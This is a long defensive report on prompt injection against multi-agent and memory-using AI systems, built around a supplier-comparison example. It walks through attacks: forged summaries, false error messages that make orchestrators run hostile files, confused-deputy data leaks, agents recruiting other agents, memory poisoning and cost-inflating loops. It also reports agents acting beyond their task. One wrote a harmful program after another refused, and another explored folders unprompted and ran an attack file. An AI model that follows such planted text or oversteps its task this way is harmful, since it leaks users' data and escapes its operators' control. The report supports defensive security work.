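Telling the summariser to ignore instructions in the history gave limited protection. In conversations where text labels marked the speaker, this cut successful forgeries from 83% to 62% with an OpenAI model and from 53% to 46% with an Anthropic one. Dabirsiaghi also tested a program that compares what the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages. It caught 77% of the forgeries and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. Recording the speaker in a separate field instead of a text label avoids the problem.

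The builder also has to label the finished summary correctly. Codex was one of the four agents that never attributed the forged approval to the user, but in all 1,008 automatic compressions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Codex, the software inserted the summary into the conversation as a user message. Since 15 October 2026, the component that reviews Codex's actions has attributed summaries to the assistant instead.

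### The isolated reader

An isolated reader limits what a summary can contain, so the system doesn't have to rely on a model to leave hostile text out. The process has five steps:

1. Before the agent opens a source, the builder or the orchestrator chooses the fields it needs and the permitted values for each.
2. Ordinary software gives the source to a new model instance that has no tools, memory or other documents.
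3. The model reads the source and fills in the fields.
4. The software rejects any value that doesn't fit its field.
5. The software adds the source's identifier and passes only the completed fields to the next step.

Hostile text may control the reader completely, but the reader can't take any action and has no private data to reveal. It can affect the rest of the system only through the values it returns.

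*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes two larger designs based on this kind of isolation. One is the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. It calls a quarantined model, which has no tools, to process that text. The quarantined model either returns an answer in a restricted format or stores it in a named variable that the privileged model can use without seeing the contents. Ordinary software inserts the real value when a tool runs, so the privileged model can send a message to an address found in a document without reading the address.

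*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this pattern formally and concludes that an injection can't add a tool call. It can still change the values in a planned call, such as the address or the body of the message. A quarantined model that drafts a reply could also hide sensitive data in it, if the system gave the model any. In the battery comparison, a variable could carry a paragraph of hostile text past the privileged model and into the analyst's report.

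Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' map-reduce pattern gives each document to its own isolated reader, then combines the results. In their example, an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate reader checks each file and returns only whether that file is an invoice. A hostile file can be wrongly included, but it can't change the recipient or affect how the agent treats another file. The combining step can be ordinary code or a model with tools. If it is a model, software must first check that the readers' answers can't contain instructions, for instance by accepting only numbers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply map-reduce to a product recommender, a task close to the analyst's.

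OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* likewise advises developers to pass only fixed fields between the steps of a workflow, but warns that this doesn't fully remove the risk.

### Reading a supplier's PDF

Suppose supplier B sends a PDF quotation offering batteries at €92 each with delivery in 30 days. The file also contains hidden instructions for any AI system to retrieve supplier A's contract. A free-text summary might give the price and delivery time, then add that a fair comparison requires A's current contract terms. The instruction now looks like a suggestion from the summarising model, and the model that receives it may have access to the contract.

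With an isolated reader, the next step receives only four fields:

| Field | Permitted value | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A number, in euros per battery | The reader |
| Delivery time | A whole number of days from 1 to 365 | The reader |
| Date | A calendar date | The reader |
| Source | The file's identifier on the shared drive | Software |

The software has to fill in the source field. If the reader could write it as free text, B could use the field to insert an instruction or to claim that the figures came from someone more reputable.

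The two kinds of summary treat the PDF's possible contents differently:

| Content of the PDF | Free-text summary | Four fields |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to open A's contract | May pass it on | Block it |
| A request that claims to come from the analyst | May record it as her wish | Block it |
| A web address for the agent to open | May pass it on | Block it |
| An invented measure of battery quality | May pass it on as relevant | Block it |
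| A false price or delivery time | Passes it on | Pass it on |
| A genuine warning about a safety recall | Probably passes it on | Lose it |

Losing the recall warning is a drawback, because safety is one of the analyst's three criteria. The company could add a field for a certificate number and have software look it up in the certifier's register. But the company has to think of each field before reading the documents, and research often turns up facts nobody thought to ask about.

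Restricting the form of an answer doesn't make it correct. A price field can reject €0.01 as implausible, but it will accept a false price of €84. The hidden text could also instruct the reader to return €84 while the visible page shows €92, and the analyst would notice only if she opened the PDF. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the attack that succeeded on 96% of free-form summaries still succeeded on 38% of constrained outputs.

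Fei and colleagues prove a general limit for systems that judge a record only by the text they read. Let *P*_L be the distribution of that text when a legitimate source wrote the record, and *P*_A the distribution when an attacker did. If the system accepts the record's value with probability *p*_L in the first case and *p*_A in the second, then:

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the attacker copies both the format and the typical values of genuine records, the distance is zero, so the system must accept forged values as often as genuine ones. Planted instructions are easier to detect because a genuine quotation would not normally address an AI.

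Information from outside the text can sometimes help. If a rival sent a quotation with an inflated price in A's name, checking for A's digital signature would expose the forgery. But the same check wouldn't help if B quoted a price it didn't intend to honour, because B's signature would be genuine.

### Separate answers for each source

When several sources report the same fact, the agent can compare them before accepting a value. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has a model answer the question from each group, and combines the answers. A bad passage can influence only its own group's answer.

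A simple vote illustrates why this works. Suppose ten pages each state how many charges C's battery lasts, one reader handles each page, and the software picks the most common figure. Without an attack, *v* readers return the right figure and *r* return the most common wrong one. An attacker who controls *b* of the pages can take away at most *b* correct votes and add *b* wrong ones. The right figure therefore still wins if:

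*v* − *r* > 2*b*

With seven correct votes and one wrong vote, the right figure still wins if bad pages replace two of the correct ones, but replacing three could produce a tie. RobustRAG needs more elaborate ways to combine free-text answers, because two answers can use different names for the same thing, such as "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha".

The guarantee applies to one round of retrieval with a limited number of bad passages. Luo and colleagues point out that such methods assume most of the evidence is honest and don't cover retrieval over several steps. In agenda seeding, for example, the attacker may have written every page that answers the second search. The separate readers would all return the same false value, but their records would still preserve the source information that provenance tagging needs.

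Voting can't verify B's price, because B is its only source. The analyst should have B confirm the price in a binding offer before she relies on the ranking.

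## Orchestrators and delegated tasks

The orchestrator reads each subagent's summary to decide what to do next. A false price in the summary can make the report wrong. A false statement about the task, such as a claim that nobody can open C's data sheet without the current contract terms, can also change which subagent the orchestrator calls and what it requests.

Delegation means handing part of a task to another agent, which uses its own tools and permissions to carry it out. The orchestrator sends a task message, and the subagent sends back a report. In most systems, models write both as ordinary text.

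### Fixed workflows and orchestrators

In a fixed workflow, code sets the order of the steps. The workflow might always read the suppliers' mail, then the contracts, and then write the comparison, whatever the mail contains. An orchestrator model chooses the next step after reading each report. Anthropic uses an orchestrator for Research because nobody can predict the steps of open-ended research, and a linear sequence can't follow up on what it finds. With an orchestrator, though, an outsider's text can influence which agent runs next. A fixed workflow prevents that, but it doesn't control the text passed between steps.

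### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a component that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. In the battery comparison, supplier B can't open A's contract, but the subagent that reads the shared drive can. If B's email leads the orchestrator to request the contract, the drive subagent becomes a confused deputy acting for B. B hasn't stolen a password, and the permissions on the drive are correct. The drive allows the request because it comes from the analyst's own agent.

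The confused deputy problem, in which an outsider ends up using a deputy's authority, is distinct from prompt injection, in which a model follows an outsider's text, though the two often occur together. The deputy may never read the hostile text. The drive subagent receives only an ordinary request from the orchestrator, so it could hand over the contract even if its model resists every injection.

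### A false error message

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed how one subagent's report can redirect an orchestrator. Their simplest attack has five steps:

1. The user asks the system what a file contains.
2. The orchestrator gives the task to a subagent that reads files.
3. The file's text imitates an error message claiming that the system must run the file as a program before it can read it. The subagent returns this text as its report.
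4. The orchestrator takes the message for a real error and tells another subagent, which can run code, to run the file.
5. The program in the file gives the attacker control of the computer.

The file-reading subagent carried out its assigned task. Triedman and colleagues distinguish the data that agents return from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, which the orchestrator uses to choose the next step. The attack works because the file contains text that looks like an error message, and the orchestrator can't identify it as file content.

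The researchers tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with models from OpenAI and Google. In the main test, the user asked the system to open a web page, which led it to download a hostile file. The paper gives average attack success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the orchestrator. However, its results for individual models imply averages of 67% to 77% for the three AutoGen setups. The paper appears to have swapped these averages with those for attacks through files already on the computer.

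In one of the AutoGen setups, the agents took turns in a fixed order, with no orchestrator model choosing the next agent. This setup had the highest average, 77%.

Three older injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran this kind of program when the user asked for it directly, but systems built on it did so in 58% to 90% of runs after the false error message. A single agent's refusal didn't always stop the attack. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote one itself, with a comment warning not to run it, and the agent that runs code then ran it.

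The models were from 2024, and the main attack needs an agent that can run code. Attacks that steal stored user data are closer to the analyst's situation. On Crew AI, they succeeded in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and on whether the hostile text came from a file or a web page.

### One agent or several

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested an orchestrator with two subagents, one that queried an employee database and one that sent email. The attacker could write to a public table but couldn't read the private one, which held social security numbers. The attacker planted text in the public table, then waited for someone with full access to ask an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database subagent fetched the private numbers and told the orchestrator to send them on, and the email subagent sent them to the attacker, a leak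 that neither subagent could have carried out alone.

When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, the attack succeeded about once in every seven to nine queries against GPT-4.1-mini and once in every 34 to 56 against GPT-4.1. It never succeeded when Claude Sonnet 4 ran all the agents. But when Sonnet 4 ran the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the subagents, it succeeded once in every six to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator could no longer recognise it as an attack.

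Naik and colleagues found no consistent pattern as they added agents, but some of their comparisons also changed the attacker's goal. In two setups, the attacker had the same goal of copying private data into the public table. Putting an orchestrator between the user and the database agent made this attack succeed more often for three of the five models, at every database size. For GPT-4.1 on the smallest database, the success rate rose from one in 167 queries to one in 42. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly less vulnerable, and the results for o4-mini were mixed.

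*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of seven, using the same model, tools and task for both. In one attack, a fake login page asked for the user's stored password. In the other, a planted forum post recommended fixing a checkout error by uploading the user's session data to the attacker's site. Each figure shows how often the attack fully succeeded in 36 runs.

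| Model | Fake login, one agent | Fake login, team | Forum post, one agent | Forum post, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

The team did much worse in two cases where the single agent usually resisted. Malla and Siby attribute this partly to lost context. The agent that held the password received a request for it without the details of the suspicious email. In the forum attack, one agent downloaded the session data and reported back. When it later received the task of uploading the file, it no longer had the information that the file was sensitive.

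GPT-5.2 seems safer in a team when it encounters the forum post, mostly because the team fails at its task. In 22 of the 26 failures that Malla and Siby examined in GPT teams, an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a necessary tool.

Dividing the work can therefore remove the context that a model needs to notice an attack. But the specialists in this study could delegate to one another freely, so the results may not carry over to a system like Anthropic's, where one lead agent assigns all the tasks.

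### ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. The security firm AppOmni found that ServiceNow's Now Assist agents could call on one another to carry out an attacker's instructions.

In the demonstration, someone with a low-level account filed a ticket containing hostile instructions. When an administrator later used an agent that categorises tickets, the instructions told the agent to copy the contents of another ticket, which the attacker couldn't open, and to find other agents if it couldn't do this alone. ServiceNow's orchestrator found an agent that could read and change records, and that agent copied the restricted text into the attacker's own ticket. By default, the agents use the permissions of whoever starts the interaction, in this case the administrator. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to send data out by email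 and to give the attacker an administrator's role.

The recruiting depended on ServiceNow's default settings, which put agents that a company published to the same chat channel in one team and let them discover each other. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, also called it expected behaviour under certain default settings and not a bug in the AI, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Administrators can indeed prevent much of it by putting agents in separate teams and requiring a person to approve changes to records. But they first have to know that their agents can call each other, and AppOmni says that many don't. (The firm has a commercial interest here, as AppOmni (2025) announced a product to detect such attacks that November.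 It gives no success rate.)

### OpenAI's Agent Builder

A fixed workflow would have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because the categorising agent couldn't have called another one. PromptArmor demonstrated a different attack that works despite a fixed order. The firm used OpenAI's Agent Builder, a tool for assembling workflows with little or no code, to build a sales workflow from three agents that always ran in the same order. The first read responses to a public web form, the second added customer records from Salesforce, and the third sent emails to potential customers.

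The attacker submitted a form response with planted instructions. The first agent passed the response on, the second added the confidential records, and the third emailed the records to the attacker. The attack worked without changing the order of the steps, because the workflow's last step already combined the hostile text, the private data and the ability to send email.

PromptArmor also placed OpenAI's guardrail, a model that checks text for attacks, just before the last agent, but the guardrail missed the injection. The first agent's reasoning shows that when it recognised an injection, it decided not to follow the instructions but to continue processing the text as usual, so the injection could reach the next agent unchanged.

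OpenAI had already warned that workflows built this way were vulnerable. It recommends using fixed fields between steps, requiring human approval for tool use, and keeping untrusted text out of developer messages, which take priority over user messages. PromptArmor's workflow had no human approval, which the firm says matches what it has seen companies build. The firm doesn't report how often the attack worked.

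A fixed order of steps therefore removes only the exposed paths that require a step outside that order. To judge the paths that remain, the builder has to check which text, data and tools come together at each step.

### Delegation that goes wrong without an attacker

An orchestrator can also delegate badly on its own. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and its agents sent each other so many updates that they disrupted the work. The lead agent also assigned vague tasks. When it asked only for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

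Anthropic responded with more detailed task descriptions and its effort rules. These rules allow one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple factual question, and more than ten subagents for complex research. The model can still break rules that exist only in its prompt.

For the analyst, excessive delegation wastes money and also increases the risk of attack. If the orchestrator asks for an independent safety test of C's newest battery and no such test exists, the subagents may keep searching, and every further page they open could contain hostile text. Similarly, in one of Triedman and colleagues' AutoGen runs, the system finished describing a harmless file, then started exploring the folder on its own, found one of the attack files and ran it.

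### Attacks that raise the bill

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an outsider makes the victim pay for unnecessary computing. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied a form in which a hostile tool returns far more text than the task needs. The system usually keeps each result in the context, so the company pays to process it again every time it calls the model. If the first call contains *P* tokens, each tool result adds *T* more, and the agent makes *N* calls, the total input is:

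*N* × *P* + (*N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2) × *T*

With *P* = 2,000 and *T* = 1,000, 20 calls process 230,000 tokens and 40 calls process 860,000. Doubling the number of calls almost quadruples the input. An attacker can therefore increase the input by lengthening each result or by giving the agent reasons to call the tool again.

In the most extreme of 243 runs, the total input reached 14,293 times that of the first call. The most expensive attacked session still cost only $3.40 at list prices, compared with at most $0.025 for a normal one. The extra cost would hardly matter for one report, but it could matter to a company that runs thousands.

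The user may not notice anything wrong with the result. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool server that drew agents into long chains of calls but still let them complete the task. The server raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. Both attacks require control of a tool's output, which corresponds to level C6 in the battery comparison. A supplier that controls only a website couldn't carry them out in this form.

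Delegation also gives an attacker who controls only web pages a way to waste resources. In one of Malla and Siby's attacks, which can't work on a single agent, the first page collected the visiting agent's role and required help from a second agent. Instructions on another page then sent the task back from the second agent to the first. This loop crashed the run in 83% of tests with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped before the second page every time.

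### Choosing how agents may delegate

| Choice | Permissive setting | Restrictive setting | Cost of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Subagents inherit every tool | Each subagent gets only the tools for its task | It can't follow a lead into another system |
| Messages | Free text | Fixed fields | Unexpected findings may not fit |
| Discovery | Agents can find and call each other | The builder lists who may call whom | Someone has to update the list |
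| Depth | Subagents can start more subagents | Only the orchestrator can start them | The orchestrator must divide large tasks itself |
| Retries | The agent tries until it succeeds | A fixed number of attempts | A temporary fault can end a search |
| Spending | No limit | A budget for the run or each subagent | Long research may stop early |

Giving each subagent its own tools keeps a single hijacked subagent from doing everything the attacker wants. But Naik and colleagues' system separated database access from email, and the data still leaked because the orchestrator passed it from one subagent to the other. The builder also has to restrict the messages that the orchestrator passes between subagents.

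Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* why protecting each agent separately may not be enough. They used CaMeL, a form of the dual-model pattern, to protect an orchestrator and two subagents. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The orchestrator's program put the summary, which included text an attacker had planted in the database, into a sentence addressed to the messaging subagent. The orchestrator had treated the database text as untrusted data, but the subagent treated the whole sentence as a trusted instruction from its user. As a result, it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

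Their solution sends the instruction and the data separately, and only the instruction reaches the receiving agent's planner. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the separate data channel. The last two figures are too close to show much benefit from the channel, so the attack they constructed is better evidence for it. The channel made the agents less useful, but only modestly so for the strongest models.

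*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections succeeded 31% of the time through free-text messages between agents, compared with 43% through tool outputs.

Limits on depth and discovery are simple to enforce in code. If only the orchestrator can start subagents, two subagents can't hand a task back and forth. Limiting retries helps control costs, as Puppala and colleagues found, but a spending limit needs more care. Zhang, Xia and colleagues gave an agent 24 long tasks, and it completed 13 with a fixed limit of $0.10 and 22 when the software allowed further spending only as the task progressed. An attacker could also exploit a fixed limit by using up the budget before the agent reads a competitor's page. Separate budgets for each supplier would prevent C's website from using up the money for researching A and B.

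In the battery comparison, the orchestrator could be limited to sending the web subagents two fields, a supplier (A, B or C) and a criterion (price, delivery or safety). It would then have no field in which to put a contract price. It could still leak up to about 3.2 bits each time through its choice among the nine possible tasks. The comparison needs all nine anyway, so code could remove that choice by running each task once, in a fixed order. Each web subagent could still safely follow leads within its own task, because it has no private data to reveal. But the orchestrator couldn't order a new web search based on the contract. If a subagent found a recall of some of A's batteries, the analyst would have to check for herself whether it covered the model named in her company's contract.

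## Memory: influence that outlasts the run

Fixed tasks and fixed fields limit where text can go during one run. But if the agent saves what it finds, a later run can load that text into a context with different tools and a different question. By then, the page it came from may no longer exist.

### Three kinds of stored text

| Kind | Who writes it | Who reads it | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
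| Working notes | The agents in one run | The same agents, later in that run | Until the run ends, unless the system keeps the files |
| One user's memory | The user and her agent | Her agent, in later runs | Until it expires or someone deletes it |
| Team store | All members and their agents | All members' agents | Until it expires or someone deletes it, even if the writer has left |

Outsiders have no direct access to these stores, but their text can get in when an agent saves what it has read. If the text enters the working notes, such as the research plan that Anthropic's lead agent saves, it can distort the rest of that run. Text saved in one user's memory can affect her reports for months. Text saved in a team store can affect everyone's reports, even if only one employee's agent read the original page.

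*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four ways an agent comes to write to long-term memory. It may follow an explicit request to remember something, even if the request comes from a web page. It may have a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. It may save a summary when it compresses a long history, and an outsider can trigger this by supplying enough text. Some agents also turn a completed task into a saved procedure for similar tasks. A false procedure can do more harm than a false fact. If the analyst's agent learned to start every supplier comparison with the test data on C's website, C would have an advantage in all of them.

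### The chance that stored text takes effect

An attack through memory needs three events: the system saves the text, a later run retrieves it, and the model acts on it. The overall chance is:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved given saved) × P(acted on given retrieved)

A builder can lower the first factor by narrowly limiting what the agent may save, and the second by having the agent search memory only when a task needs it, instead of loading everything at the start. Labeling stored entries with their source can lower the third, as can requiring the agent to recheck a stored claim before relying on it.

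*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) measured the three events in five memory systems, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent worked through a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The experimenters added hostile text to one tool result in the first task and checked what happened in the later ones. Their retrieval rate includes runs in which the system saved nothing, so the third column below divides it by the saving rate. The result is approximate because they counted saving once per run and retrieval once per later task.

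| Memory system | Saved | Retrieved, if saved | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 91% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 88% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 66% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 93% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 34% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

Mem0 and Graphiti have almost the same total for different reasons. Mem0 extracts facts from each session and often drops the hostile text. Graphiti keeps nearly everything, but its search returns short statements about how things are related, which often omit the hostile text.

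The difference mattered when Yang and colleagues let an automated attacker revise its text for each system. The share of affected tasks rose to 21.0% with Mem0 but only to 9.3% with Graphiti. With Letta it tripled to 46.3%, mostly because the model acted on the improved text far more often. In this experiment, restricting retrieval held up better than relying on the system to discard the text when saving. But it may also make agents worse at recalling old conversations. In a further test with long histories, Graphiti's agent answered 70.2% of questions about old conversations correctly, compared with 76.9% for A-MEM's.

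An attack that affects few tasks can still reach many users at some point. With Memora, when the memory store already held about 50 harmless conversations, the revised text affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but it affected at least one task in 45.2% of runs.

### GhostWriter

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested GhostWriter, an attack that uses emails and calendar invitations. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it writes to the attacker.

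The experiment covered five memory agents (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS), each on four fairly small or inexpensive models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. Each combination ran 16 scenarios five times, starting from the memory of a simulated working week.

The attacker can't see the memory but can make retrieval more likely. Many memory systems search by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. GhostWriter takes *n* public emails on the topic of the user's expected request and scores its own text *p* by its average similarity to them:

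score(*p*) = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ cos(*E*(*p*), *E*(*qᵢ*))

Here *E* gives a text's embedding, *qᵢ* is one of the public emails, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are. The attacker rewrites the text until the score is high enough. Supplier B could do the same, since any request to compare suppliers is likely to mention price and delivery.

The agents saved the hostile text 98% of the time on average. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, they later retrieved it in 79% to 100% of cases, averaging about 94%. Mem0 and ExpeL tended to retrieve it less often, with rates as low as 57% on Gemini and 65% on Llama. The activation rate, which measures how often the text changed what the agent did, averaged about 60% across all agents and models.

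The attack's average overall success rate is at most about 60%, but it can't be calculated by multiplying 98%, 94% and 60%. Torres and colleagues define the 60% activation rate as a rate "after retrieval", but elsewhere they treat the activation figures as the attack's overall success rate. If 60% is the overall rate, it already includes saving and retrieval. If it applies only after retrieval, the overall rate is lower, but multiplying still wouldn't give it because the 94% covers two models and the 60% covers four.

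Retrieval rates were lower on Gemini and Llama because of rewriting errors. Mem0 and ExpeL have the model rewrite incoming text before saving it, and Gemini and Llama did this less accurately, so the saved text no longer resembled the request that the attacker had written it to match. These errors offer little defence, because they would also make genuine notes harder to find. Llama with MemoryOS also had a low activation rate, 42%, partly because it often failed to carry out the user's task at all.

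A memory design that resists one attack can be very vulnerable to another. ExpeL had the lowest activation rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. It stores records of past actions, which the model treats as examples rather than established facts. But ordinary prompt injection succeeded against ExpeL in 92% of cases, although it almost always failed against most of the other agents.

GhostWriter's retrieval rates may be higher than they would be for an agent that someone has used for months. The simulated week contained only 32 emails and events, so the hostile entry competed with few others. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a long history of harmless conversations lowered retrieval in every system. Letta's rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the hostile text no longer affected any later task.

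### Bad Memory

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when hostile text is already in memory. The researchers tested the coding agents Claude Code (with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5). Both agents keep their memory in ordinary text files. The software loads some of these files at the start of every session, and the agent opens others if it considers them relevant.

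The researchers built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three rules in it. The rules were to add code that prints the user's private key, to install an outdated software package with known security flaws, and to recommend a particular credit card. They then gave the agent a harmless task. Each figure shows how often the agent followed the rule in ten trials.

| Model | Print the private key | Install the outdated package | Recommend the card |
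|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models never printed the key but usually installed the package, which looked like normal project setup. GPT-5.2 accepted the package rule but scored zero because it didn't run the installation, so its score doesn't show caution. The card is closest to the analyst's situation, because a stored preference for a product can look like the user's own. GPT-5.5 followed the card rule every time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

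Each rule was in a different file, so the difference between columns could come from either the rule or the file. The samples are also small. In a second experiment with the same first task, Haiku printed the key in 60% of trials instead of 80%.

That second experiment ran three sessions in a row, with an unrelated task in the middle. Haiku printed the key 60% of the time in the first session and 100% of the time in the last. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to key-printing code that the first session left in a project file, which made the rule look like normal practice. Opus never printed the key, but the rule stayed in its files after every sequence. It generally pointed out suspicious rules without deleting them, so a later session with a weaker model could still follow them. GPT-5.2 once moved the package rule into the most trusted file, which loads automatically.

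### Why the two studies disagree about saving

Both studies found that stored text can change later behaviour, but they differ on how easily an outsider can get it stored. Torres and colleagues' agents saved nearly everything that arrived by email. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make Claude Code or Codex overwrite its own memory files, though they ran only preliminary tests and give no rate. These findings are compatible because GhostWriter's targets routinely save incoming messages, while the coding agents seem to treat their memory files as privileged.

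*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* supports this explanation with two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running the same model. HERMES has a looser rule for saving and loads its memory into every session. OpenClaw saves less and searches its memory only when the model calls a tool to do so. One attack presented a false fact with no instruction. OpenClaw saved it in 8.3% of cases, and the entry influenced a later session in 5.9% of those. HERMES saved it in 64.5% of cases, and the entry influenced a later session in 42.1% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES.

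None of these studies tested a store shared by several people. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a related attack, MINJA, in which the attacker only asks the agent ordinary-looking questions. Attackers using MINJA got their text saved more than 95% of the time and succeeded in more than 70% of attacks, though a later paper calls the test conditions idealised. If a team shares one store, an employee could use this method to influence colleagues' reports.

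### Buttons that write to memory

Some companies already try to influence the memory of deployed assistants. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that open the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt includes a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but the count doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction. A saved instruction can affect later, unrelated conversations without the user knowing, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*.

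Supplier C could put such a button on its product page. The text arrives as a prompt, so a system that trusts the user more than it trusts web pages could record C's claim as the analyst's own preference.

Researchers have shown that memory attacks on products can succeed. ZombieAgent stored standing rules in ChatGPT's memory. In a Cisco demonstration against Claude Code, described by Gadgil and colleagues, a malicious software package changed the agent's global memory files, and the change survived across projects, sessions and restarts. Anthropic blocked that route in version 2.1.50. In ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that attackers don't yet use the technique widely. Companies promoting their own products seem to have adopted it sooner.

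### A false note saved in March and read in June

Suppose the analyst asks her agent in March for a summary of battery news. Supplier C has set up a page with the claim that supplier A's batteries failed a fire test. The agent reads the page and saves the claim. When she asks for the comparison of the three suppliers in June, the agent loads the saved claim and ranks A last on safety.

| Defence | Factor it lowers | The note in June | Cost in usefulness |
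|---|---|---|---|
| No memory across runs | Saved | Doesn't exist | She repeats her preferences, and the agent repeats its research |
| User approval of writes | Saved | Exists only if she accepted it | Interruptions, often about claims she can't easily check |
| Provenance labels | Acted on | Shows its source and date | Extra checks, and the agent may ignore some true notes |
| Expiry | Retrieved | Gone, if the limit is short enough | True notes disappear too |
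| Separate stores | Retrieved | Reaches fewer people or tasks | Colleagues repeat each other's work |
| Rollback | Retrieved | Remains until someone finds the error | Restoring an old copy loses later notes |

Of these defences, only turning off memory across runs reliably removes the note without anyone having to judge it. The agent may find C's page again in June, but it would then read the page alongside other current sources. Turning off this memory doesn't protect a run from its own working notes, and most retrieval-poisoning breaks in Puppala and colleagues' test still occurred without lasting memory.

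Approval works only if the analyst has a reason to doubt the claim. Showing the source in the request would help, since an unfamiliar site might give her one. To reduce interruptions, the software could ask only about risky entries. The security firm Forcepoint proposes a risk score for this. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that the system could then reject a high-risk entry, quarantine it, ask the user or mark it as untrusted. According to TechRadar, the score would rise if an entry tries to shape future behaviour or names an unknown vendor. The note about A does neither, so it could get a low score.

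Torres and colleagues' own defence, AM-Sentry, has a similar gap in its middle setting. A model scores each entry from 0 to 1 on four properties, and the software calculates:

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

The software saves the entry if vulnerability is below 0.6 and usefulness is above 0.4. An instruction from an untrusted outside email has a type score of 1 and an origin score of 0.2, which gives a vulnerability of 0.8, so the software rejects it. But a fact has a type score of 0, so its vulnerability is 0 wherever it came from. If the model rates the fire-test claim as essential, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with no trust, and the software saves it.

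The strictest setting also checks whether anyone can verify the claim and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Together with a second check at retrieval, it reduced GhostWriter's average success rate to below 12% on three of the models and to 20% on Llama. A-Mem's answer scores fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, these attackers didn't know about the defence. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing filters that check entries on saving are much weaker against anything more complex than a single false entry. For instance, Supplier C could plant one note saying that batteries from a certain factory failed a fire test and another saying that A buys from that factory.

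Provenance labels help in the June run only if the agent uses them. It could reopen the original page or look for the test in the safety regulator's records, and leave the claim out of the ranking if it finds no independent support. If C has deleted the page, the analyst can at least see from the label that the claim rests on a source nobody can check.

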